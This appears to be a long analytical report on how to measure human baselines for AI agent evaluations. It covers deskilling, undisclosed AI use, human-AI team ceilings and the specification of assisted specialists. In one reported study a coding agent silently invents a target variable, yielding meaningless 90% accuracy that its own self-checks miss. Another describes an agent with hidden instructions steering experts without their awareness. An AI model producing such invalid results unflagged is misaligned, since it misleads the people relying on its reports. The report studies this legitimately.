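These studies are weak evidence about experienced professionals. Fifteen-minute sessions with fractions may mostly measure missed practice and reduced effort, and the participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin is more relevant to programming. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that people in the experiment who used AI on unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later test of skill. But this result concerns people failing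 to learn something new, not experts forgetting what they already knew.

The closest evidence on experts comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to spot growths called polyps during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced the AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign AI use at random, so changes in the patients or the season could account for some of the drop.

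Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within chance. But AI hadn't significantly improved their detection while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Programmers who hand over whole tasks could come to rely on AI more.

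It seems plausible that programmers have lost some unaided skill, but none of this evidence supports a figure like 2.5. Researchers would need to time the same professionals on comparable tasks before and after long periods of AI use. Even comparing heavy and light users can mislead. In METR's first trial, the one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to work faster with AI, but Becker and colleagues pointed out that weaker unaided skill could produce the same result. The apparent gain shrank to about zero when a second developer corrected a mistaken report and joined the experienced group.

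### Baseliners who use AI anyway

An evaluator who bans AI also has to check that people comply. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues watched 54 screen recordings of tasks on which AI was forbidden and found three cases of AI use, or about 6%. At least one seemed accidental. With so few recordings, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 15%. The recordings also wouldn't show someone using a chatbot on their phone.

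Undisclosed AI use matters more as tools improve. In early 2025, using AI might have slowed the developers down. On tasks like Mercor's, where unaided people average 37% and a good model scores 100%, a person who secretly submits the model's answer also scores 100%. If 6% of participants did this, the human average would rise to about 41%. If a third did, it would reach 58%, and the evaluator would badly underestimate the agent's lead over unaided people.

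Recordings provide the most direct evidence that an expert used AI, such as an open chatbot or a large block of finished work that appears at once. Unusually fast results can also be suspicious. Most of Mercor's accountants took at least half an hour, so a perfect answer after eight minutes would deserve a closer look. This check only catches careless cheating, because a patient cheat can wait before submitting. Evaluators should also be careful about removing results just because they are unusually good, since that would exclude the best experts.

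METR's bonuses for speed motivate people to work hard, but they can also encourage cheating, because they reward anyone who uses a fast AI tool without being caught. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but people may work more slowly.

### What the remedies cost

Reusing old human data avoids both reluctant participants and any recent loss of skill. It also saves the next evaluator money. A researcher who worked on METR's time horizons wrote that collecting baselines had cost over $150,000. But old data only covers old tasks, which are becoming too easy for the best agents. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Old tasks and their solutions may also have leaked into new models' training data.

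Some of the old figures were never measured either. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that nobody completed the contributor's task under METR's baseline conditions. METR therefore based its estimate mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When the contributor removed all the estimated tasks, the overall trend barely changed, but the estimates could matter more for agents that can do the longest tasks.

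Supervised sessions can prevent undisclosed AI use. An evaluator could bring people to a room with prepared computers and no phones, and METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments to improve compliance. Supervision is practical for a task that takes an afternoon but difficult for one that takes a week. People also have to work without their own equipment and usual habits, which could slow them down for reasons unrelated to AI. Supervision doesn't restore skills that have already faded, and it may deter some volunteers.

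Higher pay should bring back some of the people who refuse to work without AI, but it can't restore skills they have lost. If the second trial's 800 tasks took two hours each, as in the first trial, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would raise the wage bill from $80,000 to $240,000. METR expects that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. In its survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries.

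Recruiting people who don't use AI avoids much of the problem of reluctance and lost practice. Such people are increasingly hard to find among professional programmers, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Some may work on specialised code where AI is little help. Students who enter programming competitions still practise without AI, but competition problems are unlike most paid work and much shorter than the tasks for which evaluators now need human completion times. The resulting baseline would describe an unusual group, and the evaluator would have to say so.

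Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents people from withholding the tasks they dread, but it loses the realism of METR's trials, in which developers worked on problems they wanted to solve in code they knew. People can still decline to take part or give up midway. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Few participants had reason to refuse because everyone had an AI model, but the pilot therefore measured the advantage of a newer model over an older one and produced no unaided baseline.

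## Using the best human-AI team as the standard

People seldom refuse to join a study in which everyone may use AI. An evaluator could therefore stop measuring unaided work, let participants use any AI they like, including the agent under evaluation, and look for the highest score that people and AI can reach together. In the billing example, that score was 85, reached by two very good engineers directing the agent. The agent scored 60 by itself.

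This baseline describes what a well-run organisation could achieve. A company's programmers may use AI badly today, but over a few years the company can train them, hire better ones and reorganise the work. If it compared the agent only with its current teams, it might give the agent work that a better-organised team would do much better. The gains from using AI well can be large. *cyborg evals*, a forum post, gives the example of Paul Biggar, a programmer with a PhD in compiler design, who used Claude Code to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) in one to two weeks. He thought the job would have taken at least two years without AI. METR's trials showed how wrong such estimates can be, but even if his was ten times too high, AI still saved him a lot of time.

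The gap between the team and the agent also shows whether people still contribute. The same post suggests measuring this gap by comparing a model alone with the same model plus a person.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab makes a similar case for what it calls centaur evaluations, which measure the team instead of the model. Models that get nearly everything right on an exam-style benchmark have similar scores, but the models may still differ in how much they help a person with harder work. Tests without people also miss qualities that users care about, such as how well a system handles follow-up questions and how easily someone can check its output.

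### Why no agent can score higher

Suppose an evaluator could list every way of combining people with the agent within a fixed budget, and knew the average score of each. The best team's score, T, is the highest on the list. One entry is to give the agent the task and submit its work unchanged, which scores the same as the agent alone, A. Another is to leave the agent switched off, which scores the same as the person alone, H. The highest score on a list can't be lower than any other entry, so

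T ≥ max(H, A)

However much the agent improves, it cannot outperform the best human-AI team, so a safety policy that took effect only once it did would never take effect. The agent can at most reduce the gap, T − A, to zero. Complementarity is the case in which T is greater than both H and A. A developer that announces its agent beats human-AI teams must have compared it with particular teams working under particular rules, possibly with an older model.

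Actual teams can do worse than the agent alone because the argument assumes conditions that workplaces and experiments often don't provide. For instance, teams must be free to submit the agent's work unchanged, and many aren't. Doctors stay responsible for the final diagnosis, and software companies often require an engineer to review code before it goes into use. Under such rules, a team can't count on matching the agent's score by simply submitting its work.

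Supervision also has to be free or optional. Suppose the budget for the billing task is $1,000 and an engineer costs $100 an hour. Four hours of review leave $600 for running the agent. If spending the other $400 on computing would have added more points than the review, a team that has to do the review will score lower than the agent alone. A deadline has a similar effect, because someone who spends the day reading the agent's code may have less to submit.

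The hardest requirement is knowing when to defer to the agent. A team that knows only that the agent is usually better can match it on average by copying it every time, but to beat it, the team has to recognise the particular cases in which the person is right.

A simplified version of the billing task shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose the person passes each of the 100 checks with probability 0.4, independently of the agent, and the team can use either one's code for each check. The table compares the present agent, which passes 60 checks, with a future one that passes 90.

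| | Agent passes 60 | Agent passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 24 | 36 |
| Only the agent is right | 36 | 54 |
| Only the person is right | 16 | 4 |
| Neither is right | 24 | 6 |
| Score of a team that always chooses correctly | 76 | 94 |
| Score of a team that chooses correctly in 80% of disagreements | 65.6 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy the team needs to beat the agent | Over 69% | Over 93% |

A disagreement here means a check on which exactly one of them is right. If a is the agent's probability of passing a check and h is the person's, the team has to choose correctly in more than this share of disagreements:

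a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

A person whose choices are 80% accurate therefore adds almost 6 points to the present agent's score but takes almost 8 points off the future agent's. In practice, people and AI often fail on the same difficult items, which leaves fewer cases where the person can help. But besides choosing between finished answers, people can give the agent information it lacks or divide the work sensibly, which is how the best team in the billing example could reach 85 instead of 76.

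### How actual teams have performed

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to gain where people outperformed the AI and to lose where the AI outperformed people. The experiments had all appeared by mid-2023 and mostly concerned decisions, such as classifying a case with an AI prediction on the screen. They are now mainly of historical interest for evaluating agents, although later studies show a similar pattern.

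In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested longer and more skilled work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose extra checks of the paper's conclusions.

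The human-only teams could not use AI. The AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
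| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The difference between 94% and 91% is well within chance, and the human-only teams had left almost no room for AI to improve on them. But the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning those that could affect a paper's claims (p = 0.006), even though they could have ignored ChatGPT and worked just like the human-only teams. An extra option can evidently lower a team's actual score, although it can't lower the best score the team could reach. Participants received co-authorship whatever their results and had no financial incentive, so a team with more at stake might have used its time better.

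These results came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models would very probably change the AI-led figure. To reproduce a result, a team mostly had to run the original code on the original data. Three of the organisers had done so beforehand with minimal adjustments, such as correcting file paths. Current agents can run code, read the error messages and try again for hours, whereas the AI-led teams had to carry files and errors back and forth to a chatbot. Because people did this work, 37% was not really a score for AI alone. It is harder to predict whether AI-assisted teams would still miss major errors, because the cause may be how people divide their attention when they have an assistant.

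In medicine, the AI alone performed best. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone, each by whatever margin the organisation requires. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports that 667 participants solved reasoning problems better with AI than without it, even when the AI was the small model Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that AI helped people, but complementarity also requires the pair to beat the AI alone.

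Khosravi and Huo applied their test to two earlier studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, a skin cancer. The data covered six settings and 8,723 readings, each one clinician's judgment of one case. The clinicians judged cases with and without AI support, and the researchers also had the model's own prediction for each case. A clinician or model that gave a probability p scored 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 otherwise. For example, a prediction of 70% for a patient who had the condition would score 0.91.

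| Setting | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
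| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. On average, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone in every setting, although in the two chest X-ray settings with history the improvement could easily be due to chance. They did worse than the model alone in every setting, by about two to three standard errors, so they would have scored higher by copying the model's probability each time. There is no sign that explaining the model's answers to the clinicians helped.

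The models were diagnostic systems in studies published in 2024 and 2025, so this is weak evidence about agents. A more accurate model would probably increase its lead over the unaided clinician, and assisted clinicians would match it only if they learned to defer to it more. The scores also measure only the accuracy of a probability, and a hospital would have other reasons to keep a doctor involved.

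For contrast, Khosravi and Huo cite CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed around collaboration. The agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone 18.89% and teams 31.11%. This result depends a lot on the choice of problems, since an evaluator who selects tasks that agents nearly always fail will find that people are still useful.

People working with AI also did better than AI alone in AgentDS, a ten-day data science competition in October 2025. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 challenges from six industries, such as predicting which hospital patients will return or which insurance claims are fraudulent. The 29 teams, with 80 members in total, could use any AI tools. For each challenge, an entry ranked r among n entries scored (n + 1 − r)/n, and a team that didn't enter scored zero.

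After the competition, Luo and colleagues ran three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on the same challenges without human help. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th among the 29 teams. MorphMind did best, with an overall score of 0.510, followed by Claude Code at 0.458 and Julius AI at 0.382. Models that answered a single prompt, without a chance to run and revise their code, would have placed between 11th and 14th.

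Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration outperforms either people or AI alone, but their data do not fully support this. The competition had no group that worked without AI. The agents also had only ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. The agents would very likely have improved with more time. The organisers also designed the data so that generic methods would do poorly, for example by hiding important information in images.

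The comparison also favored the agents in other ways. Opus 4.7 didn't exist in October 2025, so the teams had older models. The agents also entered every challenge, while many teams seem to have skipped a lot of them. A team that ranked in the middle on every challenge would score about 0.5, but the median team scored 0.156.

Newer models could well change the ranking. With a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.183 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.415, and several models stronger than Opus 4.7 have appeared since. An agent that reached first place would have beaten these 29 teams, but a team using that agent might still beat it.

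### Why teams fall short of their best

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as hard to design for, because someone has to work out when the person's judgment is more reliable and when the AI's is, and the assistance has to improve people's reasoning without leading them to rely on the AI too much or too little. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes that showing people an AI's answers can backfire by discouraging independent thinking. It cites a 2025 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which only showing people the model's output was often ineffective. The study achieved complementarity by giving people more targeted help and combining their judgments with the AI's.

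In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial that measured how far experts' choices follow an agent's. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers and recommend either expanding or ending it. The participants spent about an hour on the task using Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German news site about AI.

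*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions that the analysis involved, each with two defensible options. Participants had to decide, for instance, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to assess all the cooperative's members or only the farms that enrolled. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and it had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one. The participants didn't know any of this.

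They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance, so a coin flip moved the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

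When justifying their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An evaluator therefore can't rely on people's own accounts of what they contributed to a team's result.

The 86% doesn't show that participants would have accepted bad advice, because both options were reasonable and they lost nothing by going along with the agent. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which slightly weakens the protection that registration gives. Even so, the result helps explain why a team can score little better than its agent. If the expert goes along with the agent on most judgment calls, the team rarely uses what the expert knows and the agent doesn't.

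Another study from the same month does involve mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, attempt a test that a major American company had used in hiring. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, working with a GitHub Copilot agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6.

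The data didn't record which employees had left, a problem noted in the instructions. When someone gave the agent the instructions with no further guidance, it invented a stand-in for leaving from the same variables it then used to make its predictions. For example, it might label employees who attend few meetings as leavers and then "predict" departures from meeting attendance. The model's apparent accuracy of over 90% was therefore meaningless.

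Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this fault. None of the 11 participants noticed it, including the four whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts. Two participants who completed every part of the task had the agent check its own results, but neither participant caught the fault. An AI model that helped the researchers grade the work sometimes missed it too, so they had to correct its scores.

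Participants who stayed more involved completed less of the task (correlation −0.59) but understood the result much better (correlation 0.73). Those who pasted the instructions straight into the agent completed 82% of the task on average and earned 51% of the available marks for validity, while those who explored the data and split the problem into parts completed 18% and earned 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid work. The evidence for a difference in completeness is fairly good, but with so few participants, the difference in validity could be due to chance.

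The time limit probably made this trade-off worse, since the original hiring test allowed several days. A team that left the coding to the agent and spent its own time checking how the agent had defined "leaving" might have produced work that was both complete and valid. But to divide the work this way, people first have to know where an agent tends to go wrong, and 30 minutes isn't long enough to learn that. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found their first errors sooner, though this evidence is also weak (p ≈ 0.07).

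People's accounts of how they work with AI don't help much in finding the best arrangement. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how far they usually stay in charge on a five-point scale, then rated the sessions on the same scale. The 12 less expert participants overestimated their involvement by about one point on average. An evaluator testing a team in which the person closely supervises the agent has to check the recordings, because participants may mistakenly believe they are doing so.

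### How the advantage disappeared in chess

Chess shows how a human-AI team can lose its advantage over the AI alone as the AI improves. According to *cyborg evals*, the best program and the best players were close to equal in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov. Programs were better than any person by 2005, but from 2005 to 2007 a person working with a program could still beat a program alone. People disagree about whether teams kept any advantage between 2010 and 2017. They have had none since Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017.

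So teams remained better than machines for some time after unaided people had fallen behind. An evaluator who compared only unaided people with machines would have missed this advantage, and one who measured it in 2006 would have been wrong to treat it as permanent.

Human-AI teams may have lost their advantage over programs playing alone because the programs improved, even if the human players got no worse. Once a program plays almost every position better than its human partner, the partner can help only by overruling it in the few positions where it is wrong. If the partner would be right to overrule it in only one position in a thousand and can't tell which, each attempt to help is far more likely to do harm than good.

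Teams in other kinds of work won't necessarily lose their advantage on a similar schedule. A chess program has the full position and an exact definition of winning. An agent working on a company's billing code may not have been told that an important customer has an unwritten discount, or that the finance director cares more about late invoices than wrong ones. People can continue to improve the result as long as they have such information and the agent doesn't. If companies start recording more of it where agents can read it, people's contribution could shrink even if the models don't improve.

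### Estimating the best team

The best team's score is an upper limit on what people and the agent can achieve together, and the teams an evaluator tests will usually fall short of it. To get a closer estimate, the evaluator can try several protocols, or rules for who does what. The person might plan the work and leave the rest to the agent, or the agent might do the work and ask for help when it is unsure. The evaluator should always include the agent alone and the person alone as options, because otherwise the measured "best team" could score below its own agent, as happened in the clinical studies.

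Taking the highest of several results introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose five protocols would each score 70 in the long run, and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the five will average about 75 by luck. If the agent alone also scores 70, the evaluator will report that people add 5 points when they add nothing. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the best protocol on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

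The evaluator also has to decide which human work counts as part of the agent and which counts as part of the team. Even when AI supposedly works alone, somebody has to write the prompt and build the scaffold. *cyborg evals* mentions a project in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, mostly without supervision, after an engineer had built a custom scaffold for it. Counting the engineer's work as part of the team makes the human contribution look larger than counting it as part of the agent.

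An organisation that already uses a human-AI team sees the team's results but not how the person or the agent would have done alone, and repeating every task with each of them would be expensive. Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, repeats only some of the tasks. The organisation first runs a small pilot in which the team, the person alone and the agent alone each do every task, and uses the results to predict the missing scores on later tasks. For each later task, it chooses at random whether to repeat the task with the person alone, the agent alone, both or neither.

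Each repeat shows how wrong the prediction was, and the method uses these errors to correct the average. If a repeated task had a one-in-five chance of being chosen, its correction counts five times, to stand in for similar tasks that nobody repeated. Repeats are more likely where the prediction is unreliable, where the repeat takes few resources and where the team's lead over that alternative is harder to establish.

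In simulations where the team was better than both alternatives but one comparison was much closer than the other, the method established that the team was better than both in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard way of allocating the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally difficult, the standard method did slightly better, with 44% against 39%. The method is therefore most useful to an organisation that already knows which comparison is closer. For many firms with a good agent, that will be the comparison between the team and the agent alone.

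A best-team score depends on the protocol, the model and how much practice the people have had, so the evaluator should report all three with it. For the billing task, the entry might read "85, the highest of six protocols, by two senior engineers with six months' experience of this agent, eight hours, November 2026". If another pair of engineers scores 90 with the same agent the following spring, the gap between the agent and the best known team will grow from 25 points to 30, even though the agent has not changed.

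## Specifying a specialist with modern tools

An evaluator looking for the best human-AI team can keep trying new people and protocols. The assisted-specialist baseline describes how ordinary professionals work, so the evaluator has to choose the person and the tools in advance. The phrase "a capable specialist with modern tools" is too vague to specify either. It could mean a bookkeeper who asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas or an engineer who runs five coding agents at once.

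A good specification lets a stranger recruit similar people and set up the same computers. The evaluator should finish it before seeing any scores, because afterward it is too easy to adjust the specification until the agent wins or loses.

### Who the specialist is

The description of field expertise should come from the job that produces such tasks, and should cover qualifications, years in the work and the kind of cases handled. Years are easy to check but only a rough guide to skill, so a short work sample helps, such as half an hour to fix a small fault of the same kind. Kwa and colleagues thought that many of their baseliners' failures came from too little expertise in the particular task, or from giving up for unclear reasons. A work sample would screen out some of the people who lack the expertise. Recruiting from ordinary employers is a better way to get people of ordinary competence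 than turning away candidates who do too well.

Skill with AI needs its own entry, because people can know the field without having it. Suppose there are two recruits for the billing task. One has maintained billing systems for six years and uses a coding assistant every day. The other builds AI agents for a living and has never worked with a tariff table. The AI engineer will probably get more code out of the assistant, but the billing programmer is more likely to notice that the code rounds the tax before applying the discount. If a report describes both as "experts using AI", readers can't tell which mistakes the baseline is likely to contain.

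The right recruit depends on the job. The tasks in *AppSci-Bench* are to build AI agents for other people's businesses, and a simulated customer has the business knowledge, so an AI engineer who is new to the field is a realistic choice. For the billing task, the company would normally employ the billing programmer. In either case, the evaluator can check the candidate's AI skill with the tool's usage log, which is more reliable than the candidate's memory. The evaluator can also give a short exercise in which the candidate reviews an agent's work that contains a planted mistake.

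Familiarity with the project can matter more than either kind of skill. Kwa and colleagues use the word "context" for information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Context probably explains much of why METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The problems came from code METR uses for its own analysis, and maintainers graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's work. A solution got 1 if it was ready to use, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes before use and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

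In one problem, a plotting program stopped because it couldn't find an image file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both solutions got full marks. A harder problem came with little instruction beyond a note that a resampling procedure didn't reweight the runs. A maintainer dealt with it in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25. The contractor took just under six times as long, which understates the gap because the contractor hadn't finished the job.

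With only five problems from one project, the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the difference is in the expected direction and large enough to change a conclusion. An agent that succeeds half the time on jobs like the plotting fault has a time horizon of about 81 minutes if the evaluator timed contractors, and about 5 minutes if the evaluator timed maintainers. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the agents' results better, which makes sense because an agent also arrives without context. However, an employer usually wants to know how the agent compares with its own staff, and a baseline of outside contractors will make the agent look better than it would in that comparison.

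A specialist's familiarity with the code can also fall between a newcomer's and a maintainer's. The difficulty ratings for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. AI tools may narrow the gap between newcomers and maintainers, because an agent can search unfamiliar code in minutes, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody wrote down.

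### Which tools, how much practice and what to delegate

The evaluator should replace "modern tools" with a list of products, versions and settings. In *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in the benchmark's own scaffold when the evaluators told it to test and improve its work, although it also used about twice as much text in Claude Code. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same model at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through before it answers. With their human experts' efficiency set at 1, the model's was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The uncertainty around each figure is wide, but someone who knew only that a specialist had "used Opus 5" would have little idea how good the tool was. METR's pilot with a newer and an older model showed that versions matter as well.

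The list should include the ordinary tools of the trade. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI agents in chip design, warns evaluators against switching off conventional automation that engineers already have, such as stored results and automatic tests, in order to give a new system an advantage. Wang proposes four arrangements that add one thing at a time:

- engineers with mature conventional tools
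- the same engineers' set-up with AI to write and repair designs
- an agent that plans the work and runs the same tools itself
- an agent that also keeps formal records of which checks are still valid after each change

The agents would all use the same model where feasible. Wang hasn't run this study, but the design has an advantage over comparing the first arrangement directly with the last, because a difference between neighbouring arrangements has fewer possible explanations.

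Even experienced professionals need to practise in the evaluator's environment. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Agents usually get the equivalent of practice because developers tune their prompts and scaffolds beforehand. Kwa and colleagues, for example, developed the prompt for their shortest tasks on a separate set of practice tasks.

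A reasonable rule is to give people practice tasks until their scores are rising only slowly, and to report how long that took. People who work under more than one arrangement will keep learning as they go, so Wang recommends varying the order or assigning people at random.

The evaluator still has to decide what the specialist may delegate. If specialists may submit the AI's work unread, the baseline partly measures the AI, but requiring them to read it may impose a rule that few workplaces have. The profession's own practice, such as code review in software companies, is a sensible default. The specification should also state whether the specialist may run several agents at once, ask a colleague for help or have a second model check the first. The evaluator needs session recordings to check that the specialist followed these rules.

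### Four rules on AI tools

The rule on AI models determines what the comparison can show. The table below gives invented scores for the same ordinary programmer on the billing task under four rules.

| What the programmer may use | Programmer | Agent | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model as the agent | 72 | 60 | What a person adds to this model |
| The previous generation of models | 65 | 60 | Whether the agent beats present practice |
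| AI to write code, but not to find the faults | 58 | 63 | Which of them is better at finding faults |
| Any tool on the market | 69 | 60 | How the agent compares with people's own choices |

If the programmer has the same model, scaffold and settings as the agent, the 12-point difference is what a person adds. Such a difference can also be negative. This baseline is demanding, and an agent that falls short of it could still be better than anything the company has now. It is also expensive, because the evaluator has to measure it again for every new agent.

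If the specialist uses the previous generation of models, the test compares the new agent with the way people work today. Employers usually need that comparison, but "previous generation" should mean the tools that the profession commonly uses, not the most recent earlier model. That model may be only two months old, and most of the profession may never have tried it. An agent can also pass this test just because its model is newer. If the agent had scored 68, it would have beaten the programmer with the old tools by 3 points, but the same programmer might have scored even higher with the new model. The company would then have a good reason to adopt the new model, but not to use it without people.

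An evaluator who wants to measure one ability can allow AI for everything else. In the third row, either the programmer or the agent has to find the faults, and a fixed AI coder writes the repairs. The agent scores 63 here instead of its usual 60 because the fixed coder writes its repairs too. The programmer's 58 isn't comparable with the agent's usual 60, because the two scores come from different arrangements. It is difficult to draw a boundary around the ability being measured. For example, a programmer who asks the coder to "check whether the rounding looks right" has arguably used AI to find a fault.

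Letting participants choose their own tools is the most realistic rule. They pick the tools they know, as they would at work, and bad choices affect their results. But the evaluator loses control over what the score measures. If programmers with one assistant do better than programmers with another, the assistant may be better, or better programmers may prefer it. At a minimum, the evaluator should record what each person used.

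### The agent's own model: AppSci-Bench

*AppSci-Bench* comes close to the first rule. In each of its seven tasks, a participant builds an AI agent for a business, for example to check supplier invoices or review contracts. An AI model plays the customer and reveals its detailed requirements only when the participant asks. The evaluators then grade the finished agent on cases the participant hasn't seen.

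Two people worked on each task, and both had Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Neither had written the task, and they had a soft limit of four hours. The table compares their scores with the average of three successful builds by Opus 4.8 alone.

| Task | The two people | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
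| Bank customer service | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Making slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |

Across the seven tasks, people averaged 0.58 and the model 0.54. Without the invoice task, where the model's three builds had very different scores, both averaged 0.51. The better of the two people beat the model on every task except slides, but the other person usually didn't. A reader could conclude that a person adds little to Opus 4.8 on this kind of work, or that the right person adds a fair amount.

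The comparison is imperfect because the people and the model used different scaffolds. The people used Claude Code, while the model used the benchmark's own scaffold. That scaffold splits the work between a planner and a coding agent that receives only the planner's written instructions. Sometimes these instructions left out the name of the field that held an attached document. In one compliance build where this happened, the finished product never received the contract it was supposed to review. Opus 4.8 lost the field name in 4 of the 18 builds that involved attachments, but it never failed to read attachments when it worked in Claude Code.

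In the same paper, Opus 4.8 working alone in Claude Code scored 0.53 on compliance review, even when the evaluators counted only the worst of three builds for each case. The people averaged 0.54, so most of their apparent advantage on that task probably came from the better scaffold.

People made one clear contribution, which was to uncover more of the customer's requirements (83%, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8). They typically did this by asking more than 20 questions and returning to the customer throughout the build, whereas the model tended to ask its questions at the start. When the evaluators gave Opus 4.8 all the requirements in advance, its score on the benchmark's strict main measure rose by 7 points in one set-up and 20 in another, although there were too few builds to be sure how large the gain is.

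The baseline description specifies the tool, the model and the time limit, which is more than many reports do. It omits how experienced the participants were, how well they knew Claude Code and whether they practised. It also sets no rule on how much work they could delegate, so a participant who designed the whole system and one who pasted the request into Claude Code would count equally.

### AI for every step but one: TasteVal

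Jaffe and Sherburn used the third rule in *TasteVal*, their benchmark of research judgment. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each of the eight tasks was attempted by at least two of them. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review of it, knowing only roughly what the problem would be.

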